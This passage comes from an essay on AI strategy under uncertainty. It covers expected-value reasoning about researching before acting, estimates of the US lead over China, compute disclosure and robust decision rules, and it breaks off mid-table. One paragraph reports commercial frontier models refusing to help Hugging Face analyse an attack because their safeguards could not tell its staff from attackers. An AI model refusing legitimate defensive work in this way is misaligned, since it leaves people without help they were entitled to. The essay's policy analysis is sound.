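An impartial altruist might try to reach the same conclusion by setting aside whatever she can't weigh and acting on the rest. A good objection from DiGiovanni is that she could group the effects differently. A donor may say she is confident about the lives her bednets save and clueless about everything else, but she could equally say she is confident of one plausible route by which her donation makes a vast, happy future less likely, and clueless about the rest. The two groupings support opposite decisions. The parent avoids this difficulty because her reason for leaving out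 the distant future is that she cares about it less.

Ordinary moral duties also still apply, including honesty, keeping promises and not exposing people to serious danger without their agreement. A tester who finds that a model can help make a weapon should not hide the result, whatever the long-run effect. A company that has promised to hold back unsafe models has a reason to keep its word. These duties guide how people behave more than which policy to adopt. A legislator can't use them to decide whether a pause should last 12 months or 36, and honest people can campaign on both sides.

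DiGiovanni adds that, for people who reject the argument, it matters which premise is wrong. If the first is wrong because we may ignore consequences we can't weigh, near-term causes probably deserve priority. If the second is wrong because we should always form a best guess about everything, that guess has to include the strange and remote considerations that most people working on AI risk leave out. A person may also continue her work simply because nobody has offered her anything better. DiGiovanni thinks she should admit this to herself, since she will then find it easier to change course when somebody does.

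## When to research the strategic question before acting

Anyone willing to put rough probabilities on an action's effects can also estimate whether it would be better to do more research before acting. If DiGiovanni is right that an impartial altruist can't know whether any action does more good than harm, the same is true of doing research. Comparing research with immediate action therefore makes sense for people who reject his argument or who care mainly about the next few decades.

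### Why one answer can redirect many projects

Suppose forty groups are working to slow AI down. A better lawyer would improve one group's bill, but a convincing study showing that slowing AI is harmful would give all forty a reason to stop. This leverage is the main argument for upstream strategy research, and Bostrom said he did his own work to find missing crucial considerations. He also wanted people to look for "crucial consideration components", facts or arguments that change nothing by themselves but might overturn a plan when combined with others. One example would be finding that Chinese AI companies learn a great deal from American models, which matters much more once someone proposes to slow the American companies down.

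In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn wrote that the important questions were tangled together and poorly defined, that few people were able to disentangle them, and that institutions couldn't yet absorb many new researchers. He thought even a little progress could have "massive multiplicative effects" by opening up areas where many more people could work. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* credits him with the term for this work and notes that he named Bostrom as someone skilled at it.

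Whether the US should slow AI down is a tangled question of this kind, because it combines how far ahead American companies are, how Chinese companies would respond, whether extra time makes AI safer, and whether anyone could enforce a slowdown. Once somebody has separated these questions, a statistician can measure the American lead and a China specialist can study how Chinese companies would respond.

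Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, tried to make one analysis useful to people with different values by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's policies, whatever they were to begin with. For example, a race between developers could reduce investment in safety, so almost everyone has reason to put more effort into international cooperation than they otherwise would. The method works only where people with different values should change their policies in the same direction. It doesn't settle how fast AI should arrive, because someone who hopes that superintelligence will end ageing within their own lifetime has a reason to hurry that others may not share.

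Flynn's essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", and many more people write about AI strategy today than in 2017, but surprising gaps remain. In December 2026, three months after Amodei proposed pacing, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI. It reported finding good work on parts of the question but nobody who had put the parts together.

Because strategic research can influence many groups at once, its mistakes also do more harm. If a study that persuades forty groups to stop is wrong, it does far more damage than one badly drafted bill.

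### What an answer is worth

The action in the earlier example has a 75% chance of a benefit of 3 and a 25% chance of a harm of 6. Acting now therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.75. If the funder could learn for certain which case she was in, she would act only in the good one, which would raise the expected value to 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The information is therefore worth at most 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, which equals the expected harm it lets her avoid, 0.25 × 6.

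But research takes time and can fail. Suppose that waiting reduces all later benefits and harms by 40%, and that the research succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the funder acts anyway on her old estimate. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (2.25q + 0.75(1 − q)) = 0.45 + 0.9q.

This is more than 0.75 only when q is above one third. At q = 0.3, waiting is worth 0.72, slightly less than acting now. At q = 0.5, it is worth 0.90. The chance of success that she needs rises quickly with the cost of waiting:

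| Value lost by waiting | Chance of an answer needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| More than 67% | Even a certain answer is not enough |

An answer is worth most to someone whose estimate is near the break-even probability. With these stakes, it is worth up to 2 if the funder thinks the chance of harm is one third, but only 0.3 if she thinks it is 5%. If she thinks the chance is above one third, she would reject the grant anyway, so waiting costs her only the price of the research. Even a small chance of an answer can then be worth paying for.

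The calculation so far assumes that successful research gives certainty, but strategy research seldom does. Suppose a study gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not acting would cause harm. A favourable verdict lowers the probability of harm from 25% to about 8%, and an unfavourable one raises it to 57%. The funder would act only after a favourable verdict, and the study would be worth 0.75, half as much as certainty. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to her. Its unfavourable verdict raises the probability of harm only to one third, the break-even probability, so she has no reason to change her plan after either verdict.

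The funder may also be able to start now and stop if the research suggests that the action is harmful. Suppose that 40% of the action's benefits and harms occur while the research is under way. At q = 0.5, that first period is worth 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 and the rest is worth 0.90, as before. The total of 1.20 is better than either waiting or acting without research. This works only if she can stop the action's later effects, and a published training method, for instance, can't be withdrawn.

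### What to check before waiting

A funder deciding whether to wait can ask these questions:

- Can anyone answer the question? People can measure how fast chips and algorithms improve, which is why the overhang question has a partial answer. Nobody can run an experiment on whether humans or AI systems would make better use of distant galaxies.
- Can this team answer it in time? A legislator who votes in March needs it by then. A team may also lack the necessary access, for instance to records of how long AI companies keep new models to themselves.
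- Would the answer change a decision? The funder should write down beforehand which result would make her refuse the grant. If she can't think of one, she doesn't need the study.
- Would anyone act on it? A funder can act on an answer about her own grant. An answer about a national pause is useful only if it reaches people who can start or prevent one, and if they would listen.
- Can action and research run side by side? If the action is easy to reverse, or produces evidence itself, there is little reason to delay it.

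### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

Opponents of an American slowdown argue that it would let Chinese companies overtake American ones. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Donald Trump is the loudest voice against slowing down. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by up to the length of their lead before projects associated with the Chinese government pull ahead.

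If Amodei is right, and if a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of American haste, then an American slowdown is good up to some length and harmful beyond it. Research could help find that length.

#### How large the lead is

"Months behind" usually means how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast that depends on future chips, staff and help from AI.

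Even the past gap between Chinese and American models is hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese companies may be unintentionally training for the public tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months, after the US tightened its rules on renting out chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. Because the gap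 can change within months, an estimate of it could be out of date before a legislature passes a law based on it.

#### The argument from computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing, in which companies slow their research but continue to deploy AI, would be good for safety. He asks whether American national security could withstand it and concludes that it probably could. In his view, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

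More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that an American company with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, because the work doesn't divide up perfectly. At that rate, research speed would grow with roughly the square root of computing power. The American company could match its rival's speed with 29% of its own computing power (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

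He adds that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else, since (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. That calculation includes only one American company's research. If four companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 14.

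Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow development much, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He thinks a slower pace would also give companies time to protect themselves from spies, who could otherwise steal a model and erase the American lead overnight. Both arguments depend on what companies do with the time. For example, a company that slowed down without improving its security would be just as vulnerable to theft.

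The three objections he considers are that China might pool its computing power when the US can't, that export controls might fail during a slowdown, and that the US might lose its lead by accident. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the pooling objection forcefully. Whatever the national totals are, China needs enough chips in one place to train one leading model, and it had enough for training runs as large as the American ones of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. But if four American companies split the country's nine units equally, each would still have 2.25 units to China's one. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling less effective.

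The ratio of nine is approximate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the world's AI computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4.

#### How much Chinese companies gain by following

ChinaTalk's analyst questions whether Chinese progress would continue at the same speed if American progress slowed, as the fear of China assumes. Chinese companies save effort by staying just behind the leaders. They can train their models on another model's responses (distillation), wait for training data to become cheap, copy methods that others have proved, or steal secrets.

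The analyst starts with a finding by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. This is based on public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the analyst thinks the true lead is about two months longer. The analyst then uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by past progress, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers half of it, or 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the observed one. The analyst concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

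The 13-month figure is plausible. At the rates used earlier to estimate the overhang, effective computing power grows about ninefold a year, so a 16-fold advantage would be worth about 15 months. The share recovered by distillation is less certain, because the institute had little evidence for it beyond experiments such as those with DeepSeek's R1 model. More efficient use of chips could also explain why Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than their computing power would lead one to expect. The analyst doubts this explanation, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and good Chinese ideas spread to the US too.

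Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies do depend on American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an Anthropic report that five of them collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. It also quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so this may not be independent confirmation. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. He believed that copying could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

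The analyst applies the estimate to two kinds of slowdown. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, and the American lead might hardly change. The delay would help mainly by giving people time to test models, since it wouldn't slow the development of capabilities. Limits on computing power would slow development, and the analyst expects them to use up only part of the lead.

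American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. If they succeed, their lead over Chinese companies should grow, which would give them more time for a slowdown. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so it would slow down less when American companies slowed down. Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't count in full both the larger lead and the slowing of Chinese progress.

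#### How far the two analyses change the sign

The two analyses disagree about how much more computing power leading American companies have than their Chinese counterparts. Parrack puts the ratio at 3.5, while ChinaTalk uses 16 for the top companies. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a 15% cap reduces the share of computing power that a company spends on capability research from 64% to 15%. If the Chinese company continued to spend 64%, a 16-fold American advantage in research computing power would fall to 3.75, but a 3.5-fold advantage would fall to 0.8, and the American company would then be doing research more slowly than its rival.

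With the larger figure, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, so each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. The cap amounts to roughly two halvings, which would reduce the compute lead from 13 months to about six. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that by following, about three months would remain. With the smaller figure, the US could eventually lose its lead. Which figure describes the companies that would actually be competing is a good example of a strategic question that a small team could answer in time.

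The analyses can still reverse the decision of someone near the break-even probability, even if they don't fully convince her. As an invented example, suppose a legislator thinks a moderate slowdown has a 40% chance of handing China the lead, a harm of 6, and would otherwise bring a benefit of 3. The slowdown's expected value is then −0.6. Fully accepting the analyses would lower her estimate to 20%, but if she moves only halfway, to 30%, the expected value rises to 0.3.

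The case for a complete American pause without Chinese agreement is much weaker. Chinese companies could keep learning from models the Americans had already released, which would help them until they had nearly caught up. After that they would probably slow down but not stop. For lighter rules, such as compulsory safety tests, the question hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls their effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

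Neither analysis alone shows that a slowdown would be net positive, because they address only one objection. Parrack assumes that a slowdown would improve safety. Smaller AI companies have a separate objection, that a freeze would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

It is also unclear whether anyone would act on a better estimate. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China is mostly psychological, so "get ahead first" could remain an excuse not to slow down however large the lead becomes. Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's proposal, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The estimate would be more useful if legislators said in advance how large a lead would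 persuade them to slow down.

### Bostrom's signs twelve years later

The least disputed of Bostrom's main guesses in 2014 is that faster work on controlling AI would be good. Most critics of RLHF or of safety teams think particular projects bring dangerous AI closer, not that people would be better off with less ability to control AI. DiGiovanni's doubts about whether humans would use the far future well are an exception.

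He wanted slower progress in computer hardware for two reasons. Faster chips would bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare, and they might let people build AI without understanding much about it. His assumption that hardware would matter a great deal has held up well, since computing power is now the main driver of AI progress. Whether slower hardware progress would be good or bad is harder to judge, because it depends on whose hardware improves and when. Cheaper chips during a pause add to the overhang, but Parrack thinks America has room to slow down because of its large supply of chips. Someone who accepts his argument might want slower progress in Chinese hardware but not in American hardware.

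His preference for a long lead, which the top project could use to slow down near the end, is the most disputed. The American lead over China is less than a year by most estimates, so nobody has seen what a company would do with a longer one. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* supports a lead for another reason, that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the US is comfortably ahead.

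Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes a paper in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors argued the opposite, that trying to reach superintelligence first could provoke a rival to attack the project. Experts at RAND replied that such sabotage would be difficult, because AI companies can spread their work across many places and rivals may not know how far it has progressed. Whether a lead is good may therefore depend on how threatening it looks, as well as on how its owner uses it.

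Bostrom found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth was good, and the question is still open. Growth funds AI development as well as safety research and stable governments, and its total effect depends on which of these it helps most. He was also unsure whether preventing small catastrophes was good, because a small catastrophe might frighten people into adopting better safeguards. The Hugging Face attack is a mild example, though most of the stronger safeguards that might result are still proposals.

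### Objections to researching first

Researchers have disagreed for twelve years about whether a project's lead is good, which suggests that strategy research may never settle anything. This is a serious objection to waiting for a final theory, but a decision rarely needs one. Research only has to move the estimated probability of harm across the break-even point, and narrow questions are much better for this than broad ones. Within three months of Amodei's essay, researchers had useful numbers on how much of its lead the US might lose by slowing down, but no comparable numbers on whether a lead is good.

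Strategy researchers also get little feedback, so they can be wrong for years without noticing. They can partly avoid this by making predictions. For example, if distillation recovers 6.5 months for Chinese companies, and Anthropic's new defences work as well as it believes, the gap should grow towards 13 months. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the defences have cut the data taken from its models by 90–99%. The recent estimate of nine months fits the prediction, but the US also tightened its chip-rental rules, which could have widened the gap without any change in distillation. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on distillation with those that relied on rented chips.

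Research can also become an excuse for delay. Someone who doesn't want to slow AI down can always ask for one more study of China, and a funder who dislikes a grant can always ask for more research before deciding. Setting a deadline helps, provided the funder also decides in advance what she will do if the question is still unanswered by then. The calculation above assumed she would act on her old estimate. If she would ask for another year instead, waiting is worth less than calculated.

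Some strategic claims do harm once they spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that this idea has undermined international cooperation. The companies' motives don't show that the claim is false. But a rough estimate of a rival's progress may do damage long before anyone checks it, and a correction may come too late. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their assumptions with their conclusions and showing findings to critics before showing them to politicians.

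Much of the evidence for strategy research comes from practical work. The China analyses depend on people who built tests, trained models by distillation and caught companies copying Claude. Bostrom had none of this evidence in 2014, and could not have produced it by thinking for more years. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people in the field and doing research before they push for a specific proposal, because they could easily make things worse by accident.

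That is good advice for someone starting a career, but a government facing rapid progress can't wait so long. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, but they want the US to prepare for it now. One of their aims is to give the government and the public a clearer view of how far companies have automated AI research. That would give researchers better evidence on whether a slowdown is necessary, and help officials enforce one if it is.

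## How to choose actions that help whichever answer is right

Some strategic questions will still be open when a decision is due. The person deciding can then look for a robust action, one whose expected effect is positive under every plausible answer. There are several rules for finding one, but they can lead to different choices, and following any of them sometimes means giving up expected value.

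### One table and several rules

Suppose a government doesn't know whether a pause would leave a mild overhang or a severe one. It can pause AI development now, do nothing, or build the ability to pause, which means passing the necessary law and training inspectors without yet stopping anyone. The table gives invented payoffs, with doing nothing as the baseline.

| Option | Mild overhang | Severe overhang | Worst case | Largest regret |
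|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | +6 | −5 | −5 | 6 |
| Build the ability to pause | +3 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Building the ability to pause does less good than an immediate pause if the overhang is mild, because any pause starts later. It still does a little good if the overhang is severe, because the government can decide not to pause and use its inspectors for other things.

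One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Building the ability dominates doing nothing, so anyone who accepts these payoffs should prefer it whatever they think about overhang. Dominance doesn't settle the choice between building the ability and pausing, because pausing is better in the mild case.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. That is building, at +1.

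Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same case. If the overhang turns out mild, the pause is best, so building has a regret of 3 and doing nothing has 6. If it turns out severe, building is best, so the pause has a regret of 6 and doing nothing has 1. Building is again the best choice because its maximum regret, 3, is the smallest.

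Neither rule uses the probability of a severe overhang, which is the main way they differ from maximising expected value. If that probability is p, the pause has an expected value of 6 − 11p and building has 3 − 2p. The pause is better when p is below one third. Between one third and about 55%, the pause still has a positive expected value, but building has a higher one. So as p rises, an action can stop being the best option before its expected value turns negative.

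At p = 0.1, the pause is worth 4.9 and building is worth 2.8, so the robust choice is worth 2.1 less. That is a large loss for someone with good evidence that p is 0.1. But if p could just as well be 0.6, the robust choice might instead be worth 2.4 more, because at that value the pause is worth −0.6 and building is worth 1.8.

One weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone adds a permanent worldwide ban to the list, worth +12 if the overhang is mild and −12 if it is severe. The largest regrets become 6 for the pause, 9 for building, 12 for doing nothing and 13 for the ban. The pause now has the smallest, though the payoffs for the pause and building haven't changed. Anyone using this rule should therefore check that every option listed is a real one.

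### Acceptable results in many scenarios

Most real decisions require considering more than two cases. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that uses computer models to test policies in a very large number of possible futures. Its users look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, compared with the alternatives. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call this rule robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means accepting what is good enough.

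In an early study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of both. Their model had many different energy users deciding which technology to adopt. They used theory and data to narrow the model's uncertain quantities to plausible ranges, and a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values that represented the remaining possibilities. They then calculated each policy's regret in a range of scenarios. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if either the new technologies improved with wider use or users learned about them by adopting them. The last step of the method is to search the full range of possibilities for counterexamples to the conclusion.

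Robust satisficing is less pessimistic than maximin because a policy can fail in a few extreme futures and still pass. But somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. In the pause table, only building the ability passes if the standard is at least +1 in both cases, but doing nothing also passes if the standard is at least 0. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert and colleagues on how small a regret must be to count as small.

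Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the method relies on hidden probabilities. If we split the mild case into three versions, according to how fast chips improve, the pause does well in three scenarios out of four, but if we split the severe case instead, it does well in only one out of four. The world is the same either way, so a count of scenarios means little unless they deserve roughly equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer. They also defend satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If we treat each case in the pause table as a voter who approves every option worth at least +1, the pause gets one vote and building gets two.

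The philosopher John Broome rejects the robustness approach entirely. For climate policy, he recommends making the best guess you can about the probabilities and maximising expected value. Defenders of robustness answer that the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. Results can't yet settle the disagreement, because the robustness approach is too new for anyone to have seen how its long-term recommendations turn out.

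Few people who fund AI safety work have a model they could run 1,611 times, but funders can do a simpler version on paper by listing the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false and, for each one, describing a future in which it is false.

### Testing real candidates

An action is a good candidate for robustness if people on both sides of a strategic dispute could use it. Five proposals look promising by this standard:

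| Action | Its use if AI should slow down | Its use if AI should not slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compute disclosure | Inspectors can check that companies obey a limit | Governments can see whether fears of a race are justified |
| The ability to slow down | A pause can start quickly and end gradually | Officials can stop one dangerous project and leave the rest alone |
| Information security | Secret projects can't steal the models that others have stopped improving | The leading country keeps its lead |
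| Incident reporting | Officials learn of dangers early | Companies can fix faults and answer exaggerated fears |
| Independent evaluation | Regulators know when development can resume | Companies can show that a model is fit for release |

Having a use under each answer is not enough, because each of these could also backfire.

#### Verified compute disclosure

Besides their cap on research compute, Larsen and Dean proposed that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Finally, the company would convert its different chips into a common unit, estimate how many were idle, and publish the share of computing power that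 went to each use. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to systems that watch for misuse, while 7% is idle.

Without such disclosures, outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes simulations of how much computing power five leading developers rent or use, with 90% credible intervals. An audited disclosure would be more precise and would also show what the computing power was used for.

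Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every approach to pacing would benefit. Any plan that slows AI has to reduce an input to development, such as computing power or labour, or require a safeguard that makes development less efficient. In either case, a company could follow the rule on some of its chips and break it on others that it hid or misreported. The argument is convincing for limits on research, which outsiders can't see, but weaker for a rule about which models a company may sell, because customers would notice a breach.

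Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any particular detail, and they admit that capability research is hard to define. A company could be tempted to mislabel it, because moving a small share into another category would make the company look much more committed to safety without any change in its work. If the company in their example moved 5 percentage points of capability research into "other research", that category would more than double, from 4% to 9%, while capability research would fall only from 64% to 59%.

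Disclosure could also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, and a company that learns how much its rival spends on capability research may try to match that spending. One possible remedy is to give the auditor the full figures immediately and publish them several months later. But rivals could then not use the figures to check that a company was slowing down, which is one of the main benefits Larsen and Dean hope for. Disclosure is therefore a more robust way to enforce a rule than to encourage voluntary restraint.

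Governments would need similar checks on each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Computing power is a good place to start. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify its amount and allocation now or in the near future, because it is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it. The same brief warns that computing power is also contested, since some countries already restrict exports of the hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the aim as making claims provable, such as the claim that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or has had little testing. Research on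 it is useful even to a government that hasn't decided whether to slow down AI development, because the research takes time and the government might want an agreement at short notice.

#### The ability to slow down

Carlsmith calls creating the option to slow AI development "building the brakes". People would create that option now and decide later, with better evidence, whether to use it.

He also gives a reason such an option could make countries less willing to race. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if your rival is holding back, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

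We can calculate how much trust this takes if we assume that only survival matters and that two racing countries are equally likely to win. Racing then raises the chance of survival from 40% to 45% if the rival also races, but lowers it by 40 percentage points if the rival holds back. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises to about 46% if the country values survival under its rival's leadership half as much as survival under its own, and a shared outcome three quarters as much. Inspections could make a government confident enough that its rival will hold back. They wouldn't help with a government that doesn't believe in the danger, because it would race whatever its rival did.

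A country can set up ways to slow AI development without giving anyone control of the most powerful AI. Carlsmith points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. No comparable neutral body has authority over countries, so an international system for slowing AI is more likely to concentrate power.

#### Security, incident reports and evaluation

Good information security makes a pause last longer, because a secret group that might need years to catch up through its own research could do so in a day by stealing a model. Security is useful to supporters of a race for the same reason. But a company could use security as an excuse to keep evaluators out and forbid its staff to report problems. A funder could require any security project to preserve evaluators' access and the staff's freedom to report.

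The attack on Hugging Face shows how useful incident reports can be. The company reported that commercial frontier models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell its staff from attackers, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. henryaj presents this as an irony in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, but it also gives both people who want stricter safeguards and people who want fewer a reason to create an exception for defenders. Reports can backfire if they teach attackers a new method, or if companies stop looking for problems that they would have to report. Confidential reports and lighter penalties for companies that come forward would reduce both risks.

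Independent evaluation helps only if someone acts on the results. It is easiest to make robust within one country, where a regulator can examine a company's secrets without competing with it. An international evaluator might leak secrets. Carlsmith suggests reducing that risk with more neutral evaluators or checks done by AI, but nobody has shown that either would satisfy both the US and China.

### What the word "robust" can hide

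An action is robust only against the scenarios on the list. In the pause table, building the ability to pause is worth +1 under a severe overhang because the government then decides not to pause. But if the government misjudges the situation and pauses anyway, the outcome is worth −5. If the probability of that mistake is r, building is worth 1 − 6r in the severe case, so it no longer dominates doing nothing when r is above one in six.

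Someone could also abuse a capacity built for restraint. A government with inspectors in every data centre and the legal power to stop any company might use them to take over the leading AI systems. Suppose this would add a harm of 20. If its probability is above 5%, building the capacity is worse than doing nothing when there is a severe overhang. If its probability is above 15%, building the capacity is harmful in both cases.

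Doing nothing also carries a risk of abuse, so these figures do not make the objection decisive. Carlsmith notes that unrestrained development could concentrate power in a company or a government. The relevant probability is the risk added by building the brakes, which their designers can lower. Carlsmith mentions dividing oversight among several independent bodies, adding expiry dates and requiring transparency.

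An action that does well in every known scenario could still fail in one nobody has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that such actions are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown scenarios, but they aren't sure they endorse it. The argument is plausible when an action works in many different futures for different reasons, but much less so when every success depends on the same assumption, such as that the government is competent. DiGiovanni's stricter standard also covers undiscovered ways to backfire, and none of the five candidates clearly meets it.

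An action can also be robust but hardly worth doing, for example if its value is +0.1 in every scenario. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who thinks people tend to overestimate "how robustly good our actions are" and that the true odds are worse than 51 to 49. He still works on AI safety and thinks it is a great cause, which is consistent because a small advantage can be valuable when the stakes are large. An action with a 51% chance of +100 and a 49% chance of −100 has an expected value of 2, twice that of an action that is certain to give +1. But this comparison depends on the 51% being accurate, since at 50% the first action has an expected value of 0.

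#### The growth of effective altruism

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom described faster growth of effective altruism, a movement to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, as "robustly good". This was one of the more confident judgements on his tentative list of signs.

People close to the movement have since disagreed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the movement's causes, began to doubt companies based on its ideas during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023. He told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary governance schemes were (*The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy*, 2023). In June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of *JWS's Quick takes* that he thought most work to build the movement was "net-negative for the world".

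The most developed criticism is that the movement helped create the danger it feared. henryaj argues that some of its members found early evidence that language models improve predictably with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for a single model, but many researchers there were sceptical. henryaj contrasts this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction from other scientists and pushed for an American bomb only when he feared a German one.

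henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. If other companies would have scaled up a few months later, the movement's harm was small, and it also produced many of the people who now work on the risks. Critics who blame it for Anthropic should credit it with those people too. The harm from further growth is also probably smaller than it was in 2015, because so much commercial money now goes into AI that a few more recruits speed it up very little.

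Even so, Bostrom was wrong to call growth of the movement "robustly good", because he gave a single sign to very different activities. A course that trains inspectors and one that supplies engineers to frontier companies would both make the movement larger, but they could have opposite effects on the risk. A funder should test each programme separately, and be especially careful with any that leaves people dependent on an AI company for money or status.

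### Portfolios, reversible steps and triggered commitments

A funder who can't find one robust action can sometimes combine several that aren't robust individually into a mix that is. Suppose she can fund a campaign for a pause, worth +6 if the overhang is mild and −5 if it is severe, or emergency defences against a sudden jump in capabilities, worth 0 if the overhang is mild and +7 if it is severe. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting her budget equally gives +3 in the mild case and +1 in the severe one, the same as building the ability to pause.

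The portfolio can also have a lower expected value than the campaign alone. If she thinks a severe overhang has a probability of 0.1, she expects 2.8 from the portfolio and 4.9 from the campaign. Spreading the money sacrifices less expected value, and may even increase it, when the first grants in an area achieve more than later ones.

Different projects make a good portfolio only if they fail in different cases. *Have we already lost?* claims that Anthropic employed the largest share of skilled AI safety workers in 2024 and clearly a majority by 2026. The essay doesn't present this as necessarily bad. But if most of a funder's projects in interpretability, evaluation and policy depend on Anthropic staying careful, those projects could fail together.

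Portfolios suit funders better than legislatures, which can't partly enact a pause. A legislature can instead take a reversible step, such as a trial pause, or commit in advance to pause if certain evidence appears. The table compares these two options with building the ability to pause. We assume that a trial pause does a fifth of the full harm before anyone can tell that the overhang is severe, and that the evidence used to trigger a pause is right 80% of the time.

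| Option | Mild overhang | Severe overhang | Better than building if a severe overhang is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
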